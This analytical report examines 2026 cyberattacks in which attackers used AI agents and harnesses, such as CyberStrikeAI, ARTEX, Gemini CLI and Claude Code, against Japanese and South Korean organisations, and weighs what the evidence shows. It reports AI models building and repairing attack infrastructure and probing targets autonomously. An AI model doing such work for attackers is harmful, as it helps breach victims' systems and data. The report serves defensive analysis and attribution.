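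Trend Micro's *侵害までわずか6分* (roughly, "Only six minutes to a breach") shows how much a full record affects the assessment of AI's role in an attack. TrendAI obtained more than 200 session logs, dated 19 March to 21 April 2026, from a Russian-speaking attacker who used Gemini CLI, a Google program that lets a model carry out work on a computer. The researchers worked out from the logs that the attacker had done only 11% of the work. The AI designed, wrote, installed and repaired the system for controlling hijacked computers, and suggested improvements 59 times without being asked. Everything needed to run that system fitted into three short text files. If TrendAI had found the code and those three files but not the logs, it might well have described this case, too, as limited AI assistance.

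## The three cases side by side: what the servers can and cannot show

The table below shows who did each part of the work in the three cases. "Person" includes ordinary programs that a person started, and "person, with AI" means a language model helped. "Not reported" marks points that The Hacker News article about TrendAI's report does not cover.

| Stage | Case A: CyberStrikeAI | Case B: 24-day campaign | Case C: edge devices |
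|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Not reported | Person, with AI | Person |
| Tool writing | AI for forms and fake login pages, otherwise not reported | Person, with AI | Person, with AI |
| Reconnaissance | AI | Not reported | Person |
| Validation | AI | Not reported | Not reported |
| Exploitation | AI | Person | Person |
| Command and control | AI | Not reported | Not reported |
| Data theft | AI | Person | Not reported |
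| Reporting | AI | Not reported | Not reported |

The "AI" entries for Case A describe what the operator had set the platform up to do. The 19 reports show that the platform got as far as validation against real organisations, but there is no similar evidence of exploitation or data theft. Planning is a gap because it is unclear who chose the 19 organisations. Most tool writing is also a gap because CyberStrikeAI runs more than 100 existing programs, so the operator may not have needed new ones.

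The "person" entries for Cases B and C are partly inferred. TrendAI described Case B as human-led and found that AI's role in Case C was limited to tools and scripts, so a person presumably did the rest. In these two columns, "not reported" may also mean that the stage never happened.

An operation attributed to a "person", with little AI involved, may still be highly automated. The operator in Case C had settled ways of automating work, and a script can test a long list of devices overnight without any AI. If a language model wrote the script, AI contributed to the tool but made no decisions while it was running. In Case A, the model chose steps during the attack itself. So the cases differ in when AI was involved as well as how much.

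### The "workforce" reading

TrendAI describes three kinds of AI involvement: automating the whole process, supporting planning, and helping to make tools. It argues that as AI takes on more of the work, one operator can try more targets. The researchers compare AI to extra staff for an attacker, but say that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

How much time AI saves an attacker depends on which part of the work it does. If an attack takes S hours of preparation and t hours of a person's attention for each of n targets, the total is S + nt hours. Help with planning or writing tools mainly reduces S, while agents that handle each target mainly reduce t. With 40 hours of preparation and two hours for each of 20 targets, the total is 80 hours. Halving the preparation saves 20 hours, while cutting the attention per target to 15 minutes saves 35. With 200 targets, the first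 change still saves 20 hours, but the second saves 350.

These numbers are invented, and the division is less clear in practice because a good script also reduces the time per target. Still, the arithmetic supports TrendAI's main point. An attacker with few targets gains about as much from help with tools as from a platform like the one in Case A, but an attacker with many targets gains far more from the platform.

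TrendAI goes a bit further in saying that attackers now have "the ability to try thousands at once". The Hacker News article gives only one count of targets for the three cases, 19 organisations. Attackers could try thousands of targets long before language models existed, because an ordinary scanner can test a huge number of addresses in a day. But the scanner produces a long list of possible weaknesses, most of which nobody has time to investigate. AI agents can investigate more of them, which seems a better description of what is new in Case A.

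Two other security companies have reported similar uses of AI. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries, which fits the "workforce" reading well. Sophos, in *AI セキュリティ 2026 年版* (2026), agrees that the methods are not new but emphasises time rather than the number of targets. In May 2026, Sophos found an attacker whose agents wrote and tested malware to evade security products, reducing weeks of repetitive work to days. Most of that work was tool writing, the one stage where TrendAI found AI in Case C, so even AI that only writes tools can replace a lot of labour.

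The Russian-speaking attacker whose Gemini logs TrendAI studied also used AI for propaganda, fraud and stealing passwords. Trend Micro counted 29 compromised administrator accounts on WordPress websites, one company broken into and one emptied cryptocurrency wallet. It concluded that AI can increase the scale of an operation without guaranteeing large results. This is only one case, and the attacker may not have been very skilled, but it is a reason not to treat the number of targets as a measure of harm.

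### Why the cases do not form a trend

Case C, which used the least AI, began in January 2026. Case B began in August, and Case A was active in October. A reader could easily conclude from these dates that attackers moved steadily towards automation during the year.

The end dates weaken this account. The operator in Case C was still running campaigns in October, so the least automated operation overlapped both of the others. There is also no sign that any one attacker adopted more AI over time, which would be much better evidence of a trend. The cases show three ways of working that existed in the same year.

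Three servers are also a very small sample. Investigators had found about 1,000 servers suspected of a role in AI-driven attacks by mid-November, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026). TrendAI's three could be typical of the rest or quite unusual. Finding one more server like the one in Case C, or missing the one in Case A, would have changed the overall picture.

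The operators differed in other ways that could explain how much AI they used. The operator in Case C was experienced and may have needed little help outside programming. The operator in Case B wanted AI capacity, so some familiarity with AI is unsurprising. The operator in Case A worked through a list of organisations, a repetitive job that suits AI agents. Each may have chosen the method that fitted the task, in which case we should expect all three methods to remain in use.

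In May, Trend Micro had given a simpler account, in which AI had progressed in stages from assisting attacks to carrying them out autonomously. Trend Micro's *2026年上半期の脅威動向を分析* (2026) repeated this account in August with two examples. LAMEHUG, which appeared in July 2025, was reportedly the first AI-driven malware used in real attacks. JADEPUFFER, reported a year later, was reportedly the first ransomware to run on its own.

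A list of firsts like this is good evidence that the most automated attacks have become more automated. But we can learn little from it about the typical attacker, who may still work much as before. The October comparison helps correct this because it includes two operators who did not hand the attack over to AI.

Finding out whether attackers in general are using more AI would take a larger sample, collected in the same way at different times. Anthropic came closer with a study of 832 accounts it had banned for misusing its Claude models. It scored how much AI had helped each attacker, and the share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year studied to 56% in the second.

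Anthropic's sample is better evidence of a trend than three servers, but it also has selection bias. Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to classify the attackers' methods, and attackers who rely heavily on Claude usually leave more detail. The sample also excludes attackers who used another company's model or whom Anthropic didn't detect.

### Why the figures do not measure AI's benefit

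The best-known figures from the three cases are 19 organisations, 24 days and six campaigns, which are hard to compare directly. The platform in Case A examined 19 organisations in about three weeks at most, while the operator in Case C carried out six campaigns over ten months, but this doesn't necessarily mean the platform was much faster.

But the first figure is a number of targets, the second a length of time and the third a number of operations. The 24 days are a poor measure of effort, since the operator may have worked all day or for only an hour each evening. None of the figures measures successful break-ins.

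Even figures in the same units would not show how much AI helped, because there is no baseline for what the same operator could have achieved against the same targets without it. A reasonable measure would be confirmed break-ins per hour of the operator's time, with and without AI. The Hacker News does not report the number of break-ins or operator hours for any of the three cases.

Detailed logs can supply part of this, but even the 11% human share that Trend Micro calculated for the Russian-speaking attacker measures who did the work rather than what AI added. If an attacker has a model do a job they could have finished in ten minutes, the human share is small even though the model added little.

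### What the files show well

An attacker's server is excellent evidence of tools because researchers can read and test the programs on it, and can often tell which ones the attacker changed. This let TrendAI describe a 44-agent platform that no victim could have seen. A victim's logs record the requests that arrived, which may look much the same whether an agent or a person sent them.

Researchers can also recover the order of the attackers' work fairly easily, by matching each command in a history to the script it started and the results that script saved. Joey Chen at Cisco Talos followed the attack on a Vietnamese government server this way, from reconnaissance through password attempts to attempts on web applications. The files often include failed attempts too, whereas investigators who start from a breach may concentrate on the route that worked.

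Target lists are valuable because they can include organisations that have not noticed that they were targeted. They can also correct mistaken assumptions about an attacker's interests. Without the WebLogic lists in Case C, for example, an analyst could easily assume that an attacker with tools for Yamaha routers was interested only in Japan.

### What the files show badly

An attack's success is much harder to establish. The server records the target's responses, but a working login may lead to a decoy or an empty test system. A folder of stolen data is better evidence, though the attacker may have copied it from an older leak.

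This can be difficult even with a very full record, as a case in Mexico shows. Trend Micro obtained the attacker's conversations with an AI agent in the SHADOW-AETHER-040 campaign. According to those conversations, the attacker compromised six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. Trend Micro found that a news report about an AI-assisted attack on government bodies matched the campaign precisely.

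Sasaki's *高度なサイバー攻撃キャンペーンにおけるAI悪用によるスケール化のインパクトと対策* (2026), a briefing from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, summarises press coverage of what appears to be the same attack. Bloomberg and others reported in February that an attacker had used Claude to steal the tax and residents' records of some 195 million people. That is more than the population of Mexico, so the figure probably counts records rather than people. Mexico's electoral institute and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached them, and the government had given no official account by May.

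Either side could be wrong. The attacker may have exaggerated or misunderstood what the agent had done, and a government body may deny a breach because it is embarrassed or has not found it yet. Even if two investigators agree about the attacker's files, that does not settle which side is right, especially if they studied the same files. The same problem applies to the 19 organisations in Case A, where there is less evidence to settle it.

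Human decisions leave few traces on a server. A command history may show that the operator stopped after a certain scan, but not whether the target looked too difficult, the operator lost interest, or they stopped for an unrelated reason. During an hour-long gap between two commands, the operator could have been thinking or asleep. This matters for any claim about AI's share of the work, because deciding what to attack and when to stop are some of the most important human contributions.

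Attackers who leave nothing exposed may be more skilled than the three operators TrendAI studied, and they may use AI quite differently. A careful group could run a model on its own computers and delete the records after each attack.

Exposed servers may make AI use look more or less common than it is. An agent platform often has a control page that can be reached from the internet, as Team Cymru found when it searched for CyberStrikeAI. Such platforms may therefore be easier to discover than a person typing commands, which would exaggerate how common cases like A are. Advice from a chatbot often leaves no trace on a server, which hides AI use in cases like C. Together, these effects could make attackers look more sharply divided into heavy and light AI users than they are.

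In its study of an attacker's server, GMOサイバーセキュリティ byイエラエ limited its conclusion about the targets to what it could observe. The Japanese version of Trend Micro's report similarly has one section on what the study covers and leaves out, and another on what remains unknown.

### Who chose the cases and how others could check them

TrendAI chose which three servers to compare, how to label each one and which details to publish. It may have had good reasons for choosing these servers, such as the quality of the files or the link with Japan, but clear examples of high, medium and low AI involvement also suit an article arguing that involvement varies. The three cases support that argument, but they can't be used to estimate how common each level of involvement is.

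The commercial interest could affect the choice in more than one direction. In August, Trend Micro said defenders needed "machine-speed" measures because human analysis would be too slow, a message that helps sell automated security products. Case A fits that message well. Cases B and C fit it less well, and the comparison is more credible because TrendAI published them anyway. Advice to close old weaknesses also suits a company that sells help finding them, although the advice may still be right.

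Outside researchers would need several things to check the work:

1. The servers' internet addresses and digital fingerprints of the main files. Other companies could look for these in their own records, as Team Cymru did with the address that Amazon published.
2. Access to the files for a trusted outsider, who could assign the three labels without knowing TrendAI's choice. Disagreement would be most likely over Cases B and C, where the difference depends on signs of planning.
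3. Logs from some of the targeted organisations, to show which attempts reached them and which worked.
4. Records from the company that supplied the model, if anyone can identify it. These could show what the operator asked for and how often a person stepped in.

Publishing everything would be irresponsible, because the files may contain victims' passwords, stolen data and working attack tools. Sharing them privately with a national response team or another security company would avoid most of that risk. The third item is probably the most useful, since the attackers' files provide the weakest evidence about the victims' side.

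### Who the operators were

TrendAI has found no evidence that the same operator was behind any two of the cases. One group could still have run several servers for different jobs, and the overlapping dates would allow it. The differences in skill and aims make separate operators only somewhat more likely, because a group can have both experienced and inexperienced members.

Good evidence of a common operator would be something that unrelated attackers are unlikely to share, such as the same private access key or unpublished script on two servers, or data stolen in one operation and used in another. Similar methods are much weaker evidence. Trend Micro found that two separate groups attacking Latin American organisations used AI agents in much the same way, and took this as a sign that the techniques had spread among attackers.

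TECH+ reports that the three cases have the Chinese language in common, which is the main known link between them. This could mean that typed instructions, script comments, file names or program menus were in Chinese. Some of these would be more informative than others, but even the most informative would point to a very large group of people.

Instructions that an operator typed to a model are the strongest evidence of the operator's own language, because people tend to use the language they find easiest, particularly when in a hurry. Comments and menus are weaker evidence because they may come from whoever wrote the software, such as CyberStrikeAI's Chinese-speaking developer. Chinese text in Case A could also have come from the targets, some of which were in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

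Language models make these clues even less reliable. An attacker can ask for comments in any language, either to mislead investigators or because the script is for someone else. Fluent Chinese in a script used to suggest that a Chinese speaker had written it, but now the attacker may simply have requested it. The same is true of the Japanese login pages in Case A, which nobody takes as evidence that the operator was Japanese.

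Even if all three operators speak Chinese, that would not establish where they live or whom they work for. Chinese is widely spoken in China, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, and by many people elsewhere. A speaker could be a criminal working alone, a contractor or a government employee. The operators' aims narrow this down only slightly, because cheap AI capacity, the goal in Case B, is worth money to almost anyone, and land records and email could interest both a fraudster and a spy.

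Governments sometimes attribute attacks much more specifically than security companies do. On 8 October 2026, ten agencies from seven countries, including Japan's National Police Agency, issued a joint advisory about a different set of attacks. The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026) attributes those attacks to actors linked to the Chinese government and says that a company, Integrity Technology Group, enabled them. Police and intelligence agencies can use evidence that a security company rarely has, such as payment records, intercepted messages and informants. No comparable attribution exists for any of the three operators in TrendAI's report.

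## ARTEX: evidence from victims' logs and attackers' machines

TrendAI began with attackers' servers, which hold little evidence about what happened to the victims. The investigation of ARTEX in Japan instead began with logs from victim companies. GMOサイバーセキュリティ byイエラエ (GMO) inferred from these logs that AI was probably involved, then examined the infrastructure behind the attacks and found ARTEX there.

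### What ARTEX is

ARTEX is open-source software from China that automates penetration tests. It works with an outside language model to find a system's weaknesses, according to ITmedia's *日本企業狙う不正アクセスにAI* (2026). ARTEX is therefore a harness, like CyberStrikeAI, and its performance probably depends a lot on the model the operator connects.

GMO calls ARTEX autonomous, and Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, calls it "agentic". Both words describe what ARTEX can do. GMO does not explain in its announcement how much the attackers let ARTEX do on its own in the Japanese cases.

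### What the victims' logs suggested

A website's log typically records the time of each request, the sender's internet address and the page requested. It does not contain the attacker's software or instructions to a model, so investigators have to infer the use of AI from the attacker's behavior.

In early October, Japanese experts were cautious about attributing any single incident to AI but fairly confident that attackers had used it in the series of leaks as a whole. One told ITmedia, in *止まらない不正アクセス、背景にAIの“超高速攻撃”か* (2026), that an outsider could not establish whether attackers had used AI in a particular incident, but that it would be unnatural to assume they had not. Specialists from Macnica and two other security companies reached a similar view in a joint blog post published by Macnica. According to ITmedia's *「異常な事態」、AI悪用は「否定する方が難しい状況」* (2026), they thought AI misuse had become harder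 to deny than to accept.

Macnica also published a list of internet addresses for companies to look for in their logs. Cyber Security Cloud, another Japanese security company, searched its own traffic records for them and described the result in *国内で相次ぐ不正アクセス、AIエージェントによる攻撃の可能性* (2026). What appeared to be a single attacker had sent more than 1,200 requests from 326 addresses in about 40 minutes, and had done this several times.

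That is about one request every two seconds, with roughly four from each address. Neither figure requires AI, since an ordinary scanner can work much faster and attackers have long rented large pools of addresses. Spreading requests across many addresses helps attackers because security equipment often blocks an address that sends too many suspicious requests, and four may be too few to trigger the block.

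The order of the requests is better evidence. The attacker first tried to get past the login page with SQL injection, entering database commands where a website expects ordinary text. The attacker then logged in with their own account and looked for ways to steal other customers' loyalty points. Cyber Security Cloud thought the attacker was judging the responses one by one, "like an AI agent".

Ordinary attack programs also react to responses, but only in ways their programmers planned. Moving from a login page to loyalty points suggests some understanding of what the website is for. A person has that understanding but would struggle to act on it every two seconds for 40 minutes. But a person who chose each new goal and ran a script to pursue it could leave a similar log.

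GMO published its own inference on 14 October (the 15th, according to ITmedia). It described attackers who switched between hundreds of addresses to avoid being blocked and used AI to search for flaws in software versions that vulnerability notices did not list. A company running an unlisted version may reasonably think it is safe. Finding a flaw in such a version can take an expert a long time, so AI would be useful. But a victim's log shows only the attempt to use a flaw, which the attacker could have found without AI.

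Daiki Fukumori, who heads GMO's cybercrime centre, also drew on research into using logs to distinguish human attacks from AI ones. He considered it "almost certain" that the attackers had used AI. GMO later described its first assessment a little more cautiously, as a "high likelihood". It is hard to know which wording is more accurate without an error rate for the method, especially for attacks that combine a person's decisions with a fast script.

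GMO and Cyber Security Cloud both saw attackers switch between hundreds of addresses, but they may have been watching the same attacker. If so, their observations are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

### Finding ARTEX on the attacking infrastructure

On 19 October GMO reported that it had investigated the infrastructure behind attacks on Japanese companies and confirmed the use of ARTEX. Fukumori wrote that this supported the earlier inference from the logs.

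Together, the victims' logs and the software on the attackers' machines support the conclusion that the attacks used AI, because the two kinds of evidence can mislead in different ways. A quick person with good scripts might leave logs that look like an agent's, and an attacker might install the software but do the work by other means. It would take two separate mistakes for both kinds of evidence to point wrongly to AI in the same attacks.

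However, finding a tool on an attacker's machine does not show which requests came from it. The same was true of CyberStrikeAI in the FortiGate campaign. The best way to find out would be to match the times of ARTEX's actions with entries in the victims' logs. GMO may have done this, but its announcement doesn't describe it.

The discovery is encouraging, but one success is also little evidence that the log method is reliable in general, since an investigator who suspects AI in every fast attack will be right some of the time. To measure the method's reliability, GMO would have to check many attacks whose logs looked like the work of AI, and some whose logs did not, against the attackers' own machines.

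In its headline, GMO says it has confirmed that AI is behind "many" of the sources of the recent attacks, which is a stronger claim than either finding. The announcement covers seven sets of attacking infrastructure but doesn't give the total number of sources, so readers cannot tell whether these are most of the sources or a small part.

### The targets in Japan

The infrastructure where GMO found ARTEX had targeted about 20 Japanese companies, nine of them in the same line of business. Almost all the targets GMO could observe were in Japan.

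Some news reports described these targets as victims. 吳 (2026), in *AI 攻擊工具 ARTEX 鎖定約 20 家日企 資安威脅升溫*, refers to about 20 victim companies and says in the opening sentence that the attackers used ARTEX to gain unauthorised access to them. GMO wrote only that the attackers had targeted the companies, and some of the attacks may have failed.

GMO then looked for similar infrastructure and found six more machines that used AI and mostly targeted Japanese companies. Each had its own main sectors:

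1. Digital gifts and retail distribution
2. Education, gifts and printing
3. Points, gifts and marketing
4. Insurance and finance
5. E-commerce, media and logistics
6. E-commerce

EconoTimes' *GMO Says ARTEX Was Used in Attacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) correctly calls these six infrastructures "AI-using". GMO did not say that they ran ARTEX, so it would be wrong to count seven ARTEX machines. GMO also didn't explain how it recognised AI on the six.

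The sectors overlap somewhat, since gifts appear three times and e-commerce twice. These businesses may appear so often because digital gift codes and loyalty points are easy to spend or resell. The attacker in Cyber Security Cloud's logs was also looking for points. But these companies also hold a lot of customer data, which the attackers may have wanted instead.

### How firmly the eight leaks are tied to ARTEX

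Eight of the Japanese companies that GMO had identified as targets had already announced data leaks in September or October 2026. GMO concluded that a single group had caused several of the autumn's incidents, and shared its information with law enforcement.

The attackers plausibly caused these leaks, since a company that appears among an attacker's targets and announces a leak soon afterwards was probably breached by that attacker. This is not certain, because a website with a serious weakness can attract several attackers, and many Japanese companies were announcing leaks at the time.

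The strength of the link depends partly on how many targets there were. GMO seems to have counted the eight companies across all seven sets of infrastructure, but it did not give the number of targets for the six other than ARTEX. If all eight were among the 20 or so targets on the ARTEX infrastructure, about 40% of those targets had announced leaks, which would be hard to attribute to chance. If the eight were spread across all seven sets and there were 200 targets in total, the share would be only 4%.

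The figure is better evidence that these attackers caused real harm than that ARTEX did. GMO did not tie any individual leak to the tool, and some of the eight companies may have been targeted only from machines that ran other software.

An even stronger claim, that AI hacked millions of records in Japan, is close to the headline of Blick's *Un IA chinoise a piraté des millions de données au Japon* (2026), but the article's summary says only that millions of customers' data could be compromised.

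### The attacks on South Korean banks

The American security company CrowdStrike reported attackers using ARTEX before GMO did. On 7 October it described a campaign against financial institutions in South Korea in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). It identified infrastructure linked to the campaign and concluded that the attacker had stolen data.

The breaches took place between late September and early October, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The targets included Shinhan Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), which relays an article from BleepingComputer, adds that the attacks exposed personal data and credit card information and caused some system outages.

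CrowdStrike's evidence resembles TrendAI's. Folders the attacker had left open to the internet contained ARTEX configuration files, Claude Code session histories and Claude memory files. The memory files hold notes that the model can read in later sessions.

CrowdStrike used these files to identify the models involved. ARTEX mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, which the attacker probably reached through a reseller. The attacker also ran Claude Code sessions with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Grok 4.6, from the American company xAI. ITmedia says GMO did not name any models for the Japanese attacks.

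News reports often say that the attacker used "Claude", which can be misleading because Claude Code is a program that people can connect to other companies' models, as this attacker did. Bot Mutiny points out that the published account does not establish which model ran the remaining sessions. Some may have used Anthropic's Claude models, but the use of Claude Code doesn't show that.

CrowdStrike calls ARTEX "AI-driven", the label Trend Micro gave Case A, but CrowdStrike applies it to the tool. The attack as a whole was more mixed, because someone also opened Claude Code sessions alongside ARTEX. The label does not show how closely that person directed those sessions.

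### One campaign or several

GMO inferred that attackers were using the same methods against Japan and South Korea. It believes they run campaigns aimed at one country and one type of business at a time, with a separate machine for each campaign. On this view, the South Korean banks were one target in a series that also included the Japanese gift and retail companies.

Some evidence supports this. The attacks came within weeks of each other, ARTEX appeared in both countries, and the attackers concentrated on particular sectors. One of the six additional machines in Japan was aimed mainly at insurance and finance, the same broad area as the Korean targets.

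But we would also expect separate machines with separate targets if several unrelated attackers were using ARTEX, which anyone could download. Targeting a narrow sector isn't distinctive either, because an attack that works on one online gift shop may well work on another that uses similar software.

The motives may also differ. According to Bot Mutiny, the records from South Korea show no specific plan for making money, whereas the attacker in Cyber Security Cloud's logs was looking for loyalty points to steal. This is weak evidence against a single attacker, since one person can have several aims, and nobody has shown that the attacker looking for points used ARTEX.

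A closer technical comparison could help. A shared customer account with the model reseller, for example, would be much stronger evidence of a link than a shared public tool. 吳 reports that GMO and a major American security company compared the attacks in the two countries, looking at server setup and ways of avoiding defences, but the article does not give the result.

For now, the six machines and the ARTEX infrastructure in Japan look more closely connected to each other than to the South Korean case. They involve the same country and some of the same sectors, and GMO found the six machines by searching for infrastructure like that used in the ARTEX case. Their similarity is weaker evidence of a connection because that search was less likely to find machines that looked different. When it published, GMO was still investigating whether the attackers had targeted other countries.

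### How ARTEX compares with CyberStrikeAI

ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI are both free penetration testing tools by Chinese-speaking developers, and both rely on an outside language model. Attackers used both against Japan in the autumn of 2026, with similar numbers of targets, about 20 for ARTEX and at least 19 for CyberStrikeAI. However, TrendAI considered its cases distinct from the ARTEX attacks.

One of GMO's six additional machines could still be a server that TrendAI also studied. GMO did not name the software on those machines, and several companies were investigating attacks on Japan at the same time. Case A is not an obvious match, because its operator also targeted organisations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, while GMO described the six as aimed at Japanese companies. Until the two companies compare internet addresses, it is safer not to add their figures together.

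TrendAI described the CyberStrikeAI platform in detail but could not establish whether its operator had breached anyone. For ARTEX in Japan, GMO had victims' logs and a list of targets that included companies with known leaks, but it published much less about how the tool worked. Of the three cases, the South Korean one has the best-documented link between an attacker and a breach, because CrowdStrike linked the attacker's own files to a campaign in which banks had lost data.

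GMO's account also allows for more human skill than the word "autonomous" implies. According to ITmedia, Fukumori thought experienced attackers had carefully studied where attack and defence were mismatched and were using AI's strengths to exploit the gaps. He did not think the attacks were increasing only because AI had made them easy for anyone. He wrote this before GMO announced the discovery of ARTEX. If he is right, a person did some of the most important thinking, and ARTEX or another AI tool applied it to many companies. That would put the Japanese ARTEX attacks somewhere between TrendAI's Cases A and B.

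### Why a Chinese tool does not identify its user

ARTEX's Chinese origin is only weak evidence about who used it. Anyone can download open-source software, and the suspected Russian speaker behind the FortiGate attacks had already used a Chinese tool, CyberStrikeAI.

A tool's origin is still some evidence about who used it, because people tend to choose software with instructions they can read. Suppose an investigator puts the chance that an attacker speaks Chinese at one in three, and Chinese speakers are three times as likely as other attackers to choose ARTEX. Finding ARTEX then raises the chance to 60%. These numbers are invented, and the effect should shrink as the tool becomes better known abroad.

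In the South Korean case, the evidence pointing to China came from personal details that CrowdStrike found in AI coding sessions and related infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026). The details were linked to the suspected attacker and pointed to a 26-year-old in Guangdong province. Details like these are much more informative than the origin of a tool, but the attacker could have made them up, or they could belong to someone whose account or computer the attacker had borrowed.

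Stanciuc's *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike could not confirm the link to this person. CrowdStrike called the attacker "unknown" in the title of its own report. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) keeps some of that caution and says the suspect "may be" the 26-year-old. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) uses "likely", which is a considerably stronger claim.

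GMO did not publish comparable personal details for the attackers in Japan. Applying the South Korean suspect's identity to them would rely mostly on the shared use of ARTEX. The South Korean attacker also used Claude Code and Grok, but using these American products is no reason to think that the attacker was American.

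## How the attackers got in, and what breach disclosures show

Trend Micro's second claim about the three cases is that attackers still get in the same ways as before. AI may help them find a weakness sooner, but the company says the weakness is still an outdated system open to the internet or a faulty setting. If this is right, organisations already know most of what they need to do about AI-assisted attacks.

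### The weaknesses in the three cases

The two operations led by people supply all the specific examples.

| Weakness | Where it appeared | Why it lets an attacker in |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated or exposed systems | VPN devices and WebLogic servers in Case C | Anyone on the internet can reach and test them |
| Default credentials | Map server in Case B | The password is often in the manual |
| Published vulnerabilities | Edge devices in Case C | The flaw is public, but the owner has not installed a fix |
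| Open management functions | Edge devices in Case C | The attacker can use the administrator's own controls |
| Credentials left in files | Configuration files in Case C | One stolen file can open other systems |

Case A, the most automated case, gives this claim the least support because The Hacker News does not report which weaknesses the platform was checking for. The fake login pages in Case A rely on people making mistakes, which is also an old method.

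All five weaknesses are older than language models, and the three cases are good evidence that attackers still use them. But three servers from 2026 can't show that nothing has changed. Attackers could now be using the same kinds of weakness in different proportions, and checking that would take figures on how often they used each one in earlier years.

### A rise in disclosed incidents

TrendAI counted 607 security incidents that organisations in Japan disclosed between January and September 2026, more than the 594 in all of 2025. That is about 67 a month, up roughly 36% from about 50. AI attack tools became much easier to get over the same period, but the timing alone doesn't show that they caused the increase.

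But other kinds of attack were growing too. TECH+'s *日本のランサムウェア被害が約1.6倍に、S2Wが2026年上半期の脅威動向を公開* (2026) cites figures from the security company S2W showing that ransomware damage in Japan rose about 1.6-fold in the first half of 2026. Some of those attackers may have used AI, but ransomware was a large business before language models could help much with it.

Disclosures also depend on what organisations notice and choose to announce. A company that reads about other leaks may check its own logs and find a breach from last year. One attack on a shared supplier can also produce many announcements. In October, a ransomware attack on part of the Japanese cloud service IDCF Cloud affected about 500 organisations, ITmedia reported. If each had announced it separately and each announcement had been counted as an incident, the attack would have added almost as many incidents as the whole of 2025.

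JPCERT/CC, which coordinates responses to cyberattacks in Japan, received 12,932 incident reports from July to September, 8% fewer than in the previous quarter, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *サイト改ざんの報告、7〜9月は603件で前期の3倍超 JPCERT/CC四半期報告*. Within that total, however, reports of tampered websites rose from 181 to 603.

Attacks can increase a great deal without AI, which is another reason for caution. 総務省's white paper *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026) reports that NICTER, a Japanese network that monitors attack traffic, recorded about 120,000 packets per monitored internet address in 2014 and 2.5 million in 2025. The figure rose in every year but one, and most of the growth came before attackers had useful language models. It grew by only about 3% in 2025, so this trend doesn't explain the jump in disclosures.

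Few of the disclosed incidents have a documented link to an AI tool. eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) reports that GMO identified eight firms with known breaches while investigating ARTEX. Even if all eight were among the 607 disclosed incidents, they would make up only 1.3%. AI's actual share is unknown because nobody has published a comparable investigation of most of the other incidents.

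Japan's National Cybersecurity Office went further on 26 October, judging it highly likely that attackers were using AI to examine and breach web systems, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ* (2026). Even if AI was involved in many of the attacks, it may explain only part of the increase, since some of the attackers would have been active without it.

### The joint review of website breaches

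Specialists from Macnica, Itochu Cyber and Intelligence, and Secure Sky Technology jointly reviewed leaks from Japanese websites in *相次ぐWEBシステムからの情報漏洩事案について* (瀬治山, 2026). Their narrower count covers 265 cases that companies and other organisations disclosed between January 2024 and 6 October 2026. The monthly rates below are calculated from its totals.

| Period | Cases | Cases per month |
|---|---|---|
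| 2024 | 62 | 5 |
| 2025 | 84 | 7 |
| January to June 2026 | 38 | 6 |
| July to 6 October 2026 | 81 | 25 |

The rate in the first half of 2026 was no higher than in 2025, but it then roughly quadrupled. A gradual spread of AI among attackers would not normally produce such a sudden jump. CyberStrikeAI, for example, had been public since November 2025, months before the jump. One or two very active groups could have caused it, and the review found that some of the attacks shared internet addresses. A new tool or a much better model could also have caused it.

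The reviewers counted a breach at a shared supplier only once, even when it led to multiple announcements. They also left out ransomware, attacks with passwords stolen from other services, and other cases they thought were the work of different groups. This makes the count more useful for following one kind of attack, but the cases look alike partly because the reviewers selected them that way.

Website leaks may account for around a third of the overall rise. At 2025 rates, TrendAI would have counted about 446 incidents in nine months, and the joint review about 64 cases by 6 October. The actual figures were about 160 and 55 higher, respectively. This estimate is very rough because the periods differ slightly and the two teams may have counted differently.

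*国内で相次ぐWebシステムからの情報漏えい* (2026), by the security company LAC, gives the same totals, 119 cases in 2026 and 81 since July, and describes them as LAC's own count. Two independent counts would be unlikely to match exactly, so it is safer to treat them as one. LAC also adds some evidence of its own, reporting that server break-ins had become a much larger share of the calls to its emergency response centre.

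### What caused the leaks

The reviewers sorted the 81 recent cases by the cause that each organisation had announced:

1. Flaws in shared software, such as a website's publishing system or a plug-in: nine cases.
2. Stolen or guessed passwords: four cases.
3. Faulty settings or access controls on a particular site: three cases.
4. Not enough explanation to tell: 65 cases, or 80%.

So many of the breaches are unexplained that the other 16 are weak evidence of which cause is most common. Those 16 may also not be typical, because a company might find it easier to announce a flaw in somebody else's product than a mistake in its own website.

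The reviewers learned more from logs and from incidents they had helped to handle. In these, attackers examined whole sites and tried whatever might give them data. They looked especially closely at APIs, the interfaces that phone apps and web pages use to request information from a server. Some APIs returned more data than the app needed, and others let anonymous visitors use functions meant for members.

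These kinds of mistake are old, but attackers used to exploit them less. A mistake in one site's API works only on that site and takes time to find, while a flaw in shared software can work on thousands of sites. The reviewers thought it unrealistic for people to do this by hand across so many sites, although they had no log proving that the attackers used AI.

TrendAI's claim is therefore right about the kinds of weakness attackers use, but it may understate how much their choice among them has changed. Attackers now have reason to look for mistakes that were once too tedious to be worth finding. The reviewers had seen no sign that AI was finding and exploiting unknown flaws in shared software, which would have been a much bigger change.

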